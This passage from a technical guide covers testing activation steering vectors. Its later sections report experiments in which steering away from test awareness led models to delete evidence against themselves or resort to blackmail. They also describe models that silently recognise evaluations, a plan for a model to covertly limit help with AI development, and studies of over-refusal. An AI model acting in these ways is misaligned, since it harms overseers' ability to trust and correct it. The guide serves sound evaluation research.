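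The company should also state the layer, the token positions and the relative strength of the push, giving both the average strength and its range over tokens. The range matters because a push of length 8 has a relative strength of 0.4 on an activation of length 20, but only 0.13 on one of length 60.

### Sweep the coefficient in both directions

The next step is to try increasingly large positive and negative coefficients until the output becomes unusable, because stopping at the first good setting doesn't show how much room is left. Two vectors may score equally well at α = 2, but if one makes the text unusable at 2.5 and the other only at 6, the first leaves almost no margin for more sensitive prompts. Negative coefficients are worth testing even if nobody plans to use them, because they are needed for the sign test, which separates side effects that reverse with the sign from general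 damage.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the coefficient in two steps. The first is to find α*, the largest coefficient before the model clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that the output hardly depends on the prompt. One can check for the second sign by comparing the steered model's next-token probabilities across several unrelated prompts. The second step is to search between 0 and α* for the coefficient that most strengthens the concept while keeping any loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy loss.

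Their quadratic rule for the loss can supply a starting point for this search. For a budget of B, it gives

α ≈ √(2B / variance of the slopes)

In the earlier joy example, the variance was 0.146, so a budget of 0.05 gives an estimate of α ≈ 0.83. An exact calculation gives about 0.71, so the search is still necessary. The coefficient it finds is a compromise, since the best one varies from prompt to prompt.

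### Measure probabilities, behaviour and coherence separately

Samples can miss changes in rare words, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues warned. Suppose steering raises the chance of an unwanted word tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. There is still a 74% chance that the word won't appear in 300 samples. Comparing the model's probabilities for the word with and without steering would reveal the change.

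A test needs sampled replies as well as token probabilities, because behaviours such as flattery depend on the whole reply. It also needs a separate coherence score, because a judge may give garbled text a low trait score regardless of how the vector affected the trait.

The measured rate of flattery also depends on whether garbled replies are counted. If 100 steered replies include 20 garbled ones and 8 flattering ones, flattery appears in 8% of all replies but 10% of the coherent ones. If most of the garbled replies come from prompts that produced flattery without steering, both figures overstate how well the vector works. Reporting all the counts lets readers see the problem.

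### Compare with control vectors and a plain prompt

A steering vector may change behaviour because of the concept it represents or because adding any vector of that length disrupts the model. Control vectors help distinguish these causes if they match the steering vector's length everywhere it is added. A random vector tests whether an arbitrary direction has the same effect. A randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder feature is often a stricter control because its direction occurs in the model's own activations. A difference-of-means vector for an unrelated topic is also useful because it is made by the same procedure as the steering vector and may share its accidental properties.

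A vector for a closely related idea can help show which part of a concept causes a behaviour. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* examines whether bad behaviour came from steering towards automated grading or away from human review. It tests a vector for human grading, as well as a random vector at the same coefficient as the original. Using the same coefficient makes the comparison fair only if the vectors have the same length.

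One control vector is too few, because a steering vector no different in kind from k controls would still have the largest effect with probability 1/(k + 1). This probability is 50% with one control, 9% with ten and 5% with 19.

The company should also try a plain instruction, such as telling the assistant not to flatter anyone. If this works as well and does less damage, the company has little reason to steer. Comparing steering with an instruction is also a fairer way to judge its side effects, because prompts have side effects too.

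### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, set out a framework for deciding which side effects to measure. They use "specificity" for how well steering changes only the intended property, and divide it into three parts:

- **General specificity:** fluency and unrelated abilities, such as knowledge and arithmetic, stay the same.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviours that ought to stay the same do so.
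- **Robust specificity:** those related behaviours also stay the same on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

For each part of their framework, Goyal and Daumé subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's. For the flattery vector, a sensible control behaviour would be agreeing with customers who are right. Of twelve earlier works they reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity. *SteeringSafety* covers many more behaviours, but this framework helps testers choose the ones most likely to get worse.

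Goyal and Daumé tested steering on over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer such requests while still refusing harmful ones. They compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 examples to make the vectors and 100 more to choose the coefficient and the position. The examples included refusals of harmful requests, to make the vectors less likely to weaken those refusals. The table gives percentages before and after steering with a difference of means.

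| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 |

All four models answered more harmless requests, and three of them remained about as safe on harmful ones. But the figures may slightly overstate the models' safety, because Goyal and Daumé chose the coefficient that best balanced answering harmless requests against refusing harmful ones. On prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, all five methods made all four models less safe, which testing only ordinary harmful requests would not have revealed.

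A good score on one kind of specificity can result from failure on another. For example, one method trains a vector directly on examples of helpful answers. On Qwen2.5 7B, it made replies to harmful requests 5 points safer, but MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33% and perplexity rose from about 4 to 16. The model may have become safer mainly because it could no longer write useful answers.

### How many test items it takes

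Goyal and Daumé report that Llama 3.1 8B's 7-point fall on MMLU was not statistically significant. The fall could be due to chance, but it could also be real, and a real loss of that size would matter to most users. Small tests can easily miss real harm. With 100 harmful requests per condition, a test would miss a true fall in safety from 97% to 93% about three times in four.

To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of items needed in each condition is roughly

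n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this gives about 2,900 items with steering and another 2,900 without. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many.

Using the same items in both conditions can greatly reduce this number. Suppose steering turns 7% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, which is also a net fall of 3 points. A paired test then needs only about 960 items, each answered with and without steering. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if the two sets of answers agree no more often than they would by chance.

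A company that wants to show that steering lowers accuracy by less than 3 points should report a confidence interval for the change. Suppose accuracy is 80% without steering and 79% with it, each measured on a separate set of 500 items. The 95% interval for the change then runs from about −6 to +4 points. The measured loss of 1 point is within the company's limit, but the interval includes losses up to twice that limit.

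An intervention that passes every test may still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no failures in 300 trials is therefore enough to rule out rates much above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

Testing many behaviours raises the risk of false alarms. Even if steering changes nothing, twenty off-target tests at the 5% level give one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests reduces this risk, but detecting the fall from 80% to 77% then takes about 5,600 items per condition. It may take less testing to use the first round as a screen and then repeat the tests that suggest a change on new items.

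Repeated samples from one prompt also count for less than they seem to. Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, or 384 in total. If completions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, these are worth

384 / (1 + 31 × 0.3) ≈ 37

independent samples. Adding prompts therefore usually helps more than adding samples per prompt. Cost can limit both. In its 2024 study of 29 features, Anthropic attributed some of the noise to small samples but judged larger ones too expensive to run.

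### Look at individual inputs, combinations and long replies

Tan and colleagues found that average scores can improve while scores on many inputs get worse. The company should therefore report the share of prompts whose scores got worse, and read the worst cases. For example, it may find that flattery fell overall but rose for customers who write in a certain language. The overall figure would then be a poor guide for a branch that serves mostly those customers.

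Every combination of vectors that users will encounter needs its own test. If users can switch five vectors on and off, there are 31 possible combinations, and only five of them are single vectors. Each combination also needs its own coefficient sweep, because strengths that are safe for each vector alone may be too high together. If that is too many tests to run, the company can offer fewer combinations. The tests should include the finished product's system prompt, since it also affects the activations that the vectors change.

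The last round of testing should use long conversations and kinds of prompts that were not used to choose the coefficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that steering had to be weaker in multi-turn conversations than in single prompts, or the model's output degraded.

### Steering a model to stop it recognising tests

That system card describes using steering to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises that a scenario is a test, as models sometimes do. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic subtracted vectors related to being tested and looked for changes in behaviour. Some of these vectors were sparse-autoencoder features for ideas such as fake content or living in a simulation. Four were differences between activations on two short texts, for example one describing an AI in a simulated test and one describing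 an AI in a conversation.

The main experiment used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the vectors made it mention testing less often. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some vectors, rose to 1% to 5% for others, and reached 8% to 9% at most. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering. The effect depended heavily on the scenarios. In a set about financial crime, no vector produced any misaligned actions.

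Anthropic used ten random sparse-autoencoder features as controls, each the same length as the features that represent being tested. The controls reduced mentions of testing less than those features did and produced no misaligned actions. This is decent evidence that adding a vector of that length doesn't generally make Claude misbehave, especially since several of the test-related vectors did. However, Anthropic did not give the four difference vectors a standard length, so their effects could partly come from their greater length.

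The smaller increases could also be due to chance. If the model's behaviour changes on five of 100 prompts and gets worse on all five, the probability that chance alone would push all five in the same direction is about 6%. For eight prompts, it is below 1%. Anthropic also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without much degradation. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often the model would misbehave in real use, although this tuning is reasonable when searching for bad behaviour.

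A later experiment gives more reason to doubt that unrelated vectors are neutral. The UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, one control vector came from two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf, and it changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector representing the idea of being tested.

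Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none and to frequent remarks about being tested. General damage to the model can't easily explain an effect that reverses when the vector's sign is flipped. The shelf vector may have overlapped with a direction that matters for blackmail, because it came from a single pair of sentences, which could easily differ in unintended ways. The institute's team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real tendency to behave better in tests.

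The two sets of results may be compatible, because the institute steered all layers of a different model at once and made its controls from pairs of sentences. Random controls also did little in another Anthropic experiment, described in a passage that *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes, apparently from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026). One vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

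Even if steering has a far larger effect than any control, that doesn't show that the model misbehaved because it stopped recognising the test. Anthropic mentions that its vectors may combine the idea of being tested with ethical behaviour, though it thinks this unlikely, and that steering may simply have made the model reason less carefully. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that one of the features was for AI safety. Suppressing that feature could plausibly change more than a model's ability to recognise tests.

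In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic also considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 detects misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested. If so, the model would make the same check with real users, and the steered model would behave worse than the deployed one. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), suppressing test awareness made some open models safer and others less safe.

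Experiments that don't add a vector avoid some of these objections. Anthropic measured how active the test-related features were in 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among replies that didn't mention testing, feature activity predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance, which suggests a weak link between the features and the model's natural behaviour.

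Researchers can also test the method on a case where they already know the right answer. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes training a model to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to its Python code only when it thinks it is being evaluated. Steering then made the model act as it does in deployment, even during an evaluation. This shows that the method can work, at least for a simple habit that researchers trained into the model.

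Any misbehaviour that appears under steering is worth investigating, whatever its cause, but finding none is only limited reassurance, because the model may still recognise the test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz reports that steering Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its statements about being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness.

Anthropic also planned to steer a model in public use. In June 2026, it announced that Claude Fable 5 might covertly limit its help with developing frontier AI models, using methods that included steering vectors. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong objections, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Users who don't know a vector is active are unlikely to report its side effects, so the developer's own tests matter even more when steering is covert.

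### When a test fails

Lowering the coefficient is the easiest remedy. It helps more with broken text than with a vector that carries a second concept. Sometimes no strength works. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* reports that steering with a murder-related feature could not bring the murder rate in a test scenario close to zero without breaking many of the responses.

Another option is to steer only when it is needed. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text, such as toxic comments, from ordinary text. The classifier's output g, between 0 and 1, sets how much steering each token gets. For an added vector, the method becomes

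h ← h + α g(h) v

With α = 2, a token that the classifier rates at 0.9 gets 1.8v, and one rated at 0.05 gets 0.1v. The classifier is trained on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, so the researchers first reduce the activations to their five main directions of variation to keep it from fitting noise.

They compared this with a fixed difference-of-means vector, adding both at the output of the attention blocks. For each method, they chose the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives toxicity scores in percent.

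| Model | No steering | Fixed strength | Strength set per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

In one example, the classifier kept steering from changing the subject of an unrelated story. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and asked it to continue a fairy tale about an old man and his two sons. With fixed steering, the continuation switched to programming. With the classifier and twice the coefficient, it remained a story about an old man and his children.

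The limits on damage are less strict than they look, because Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on exam questions. The classifier should hardly steer on such text, so these scores are weak evidence of the quality of replies to toxic prompts, where steering is strong. Conditional steering also depends on identifying which prompts need steering, and a similar approach failed at this for bias in *SteeringSafety*. Anyone who uses a classifier should measure how often it misses a prompt that needs steering and how often it steers one that doesn't.

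If neither remedy works, a prompt or fine-tuning may work better. Someone who only wants to know what a model represents can read its activations without changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does this in its section on model internals, using a natural language autoencoder, a network that turns an activation into a written description. Some of the descriptions suggested that an early version of the model recognised that it was being evaluated, never mentioned it and behaved well anyway. Such descriptions can be wrong, and they can't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the evaluation.

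After any change, the company should rerun the tests with new prompts, starting from the coefficient sweep. If the company keeps adjusting the vector until it passes the same 300 prompts, those prompts no longer provide an independent test.

### What no finite set of tests can show

Passing every test can't show that steering is safe on every input. A limit on the failure rate, such as "below 1%", applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Even among those prompts, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause about 100 failures in a million conversations, and ruling out higher rates takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing for robust specificity covers more kinds of prompt, but only those the testers think to include.

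Behaviour on a finite set of prompts cannot show whether a vector works through the mechanism the model normally uses or through a hidden pathway. The results also apply only to the version of the model tested, since further training can change both its activations and how the later layers respond to the vector.
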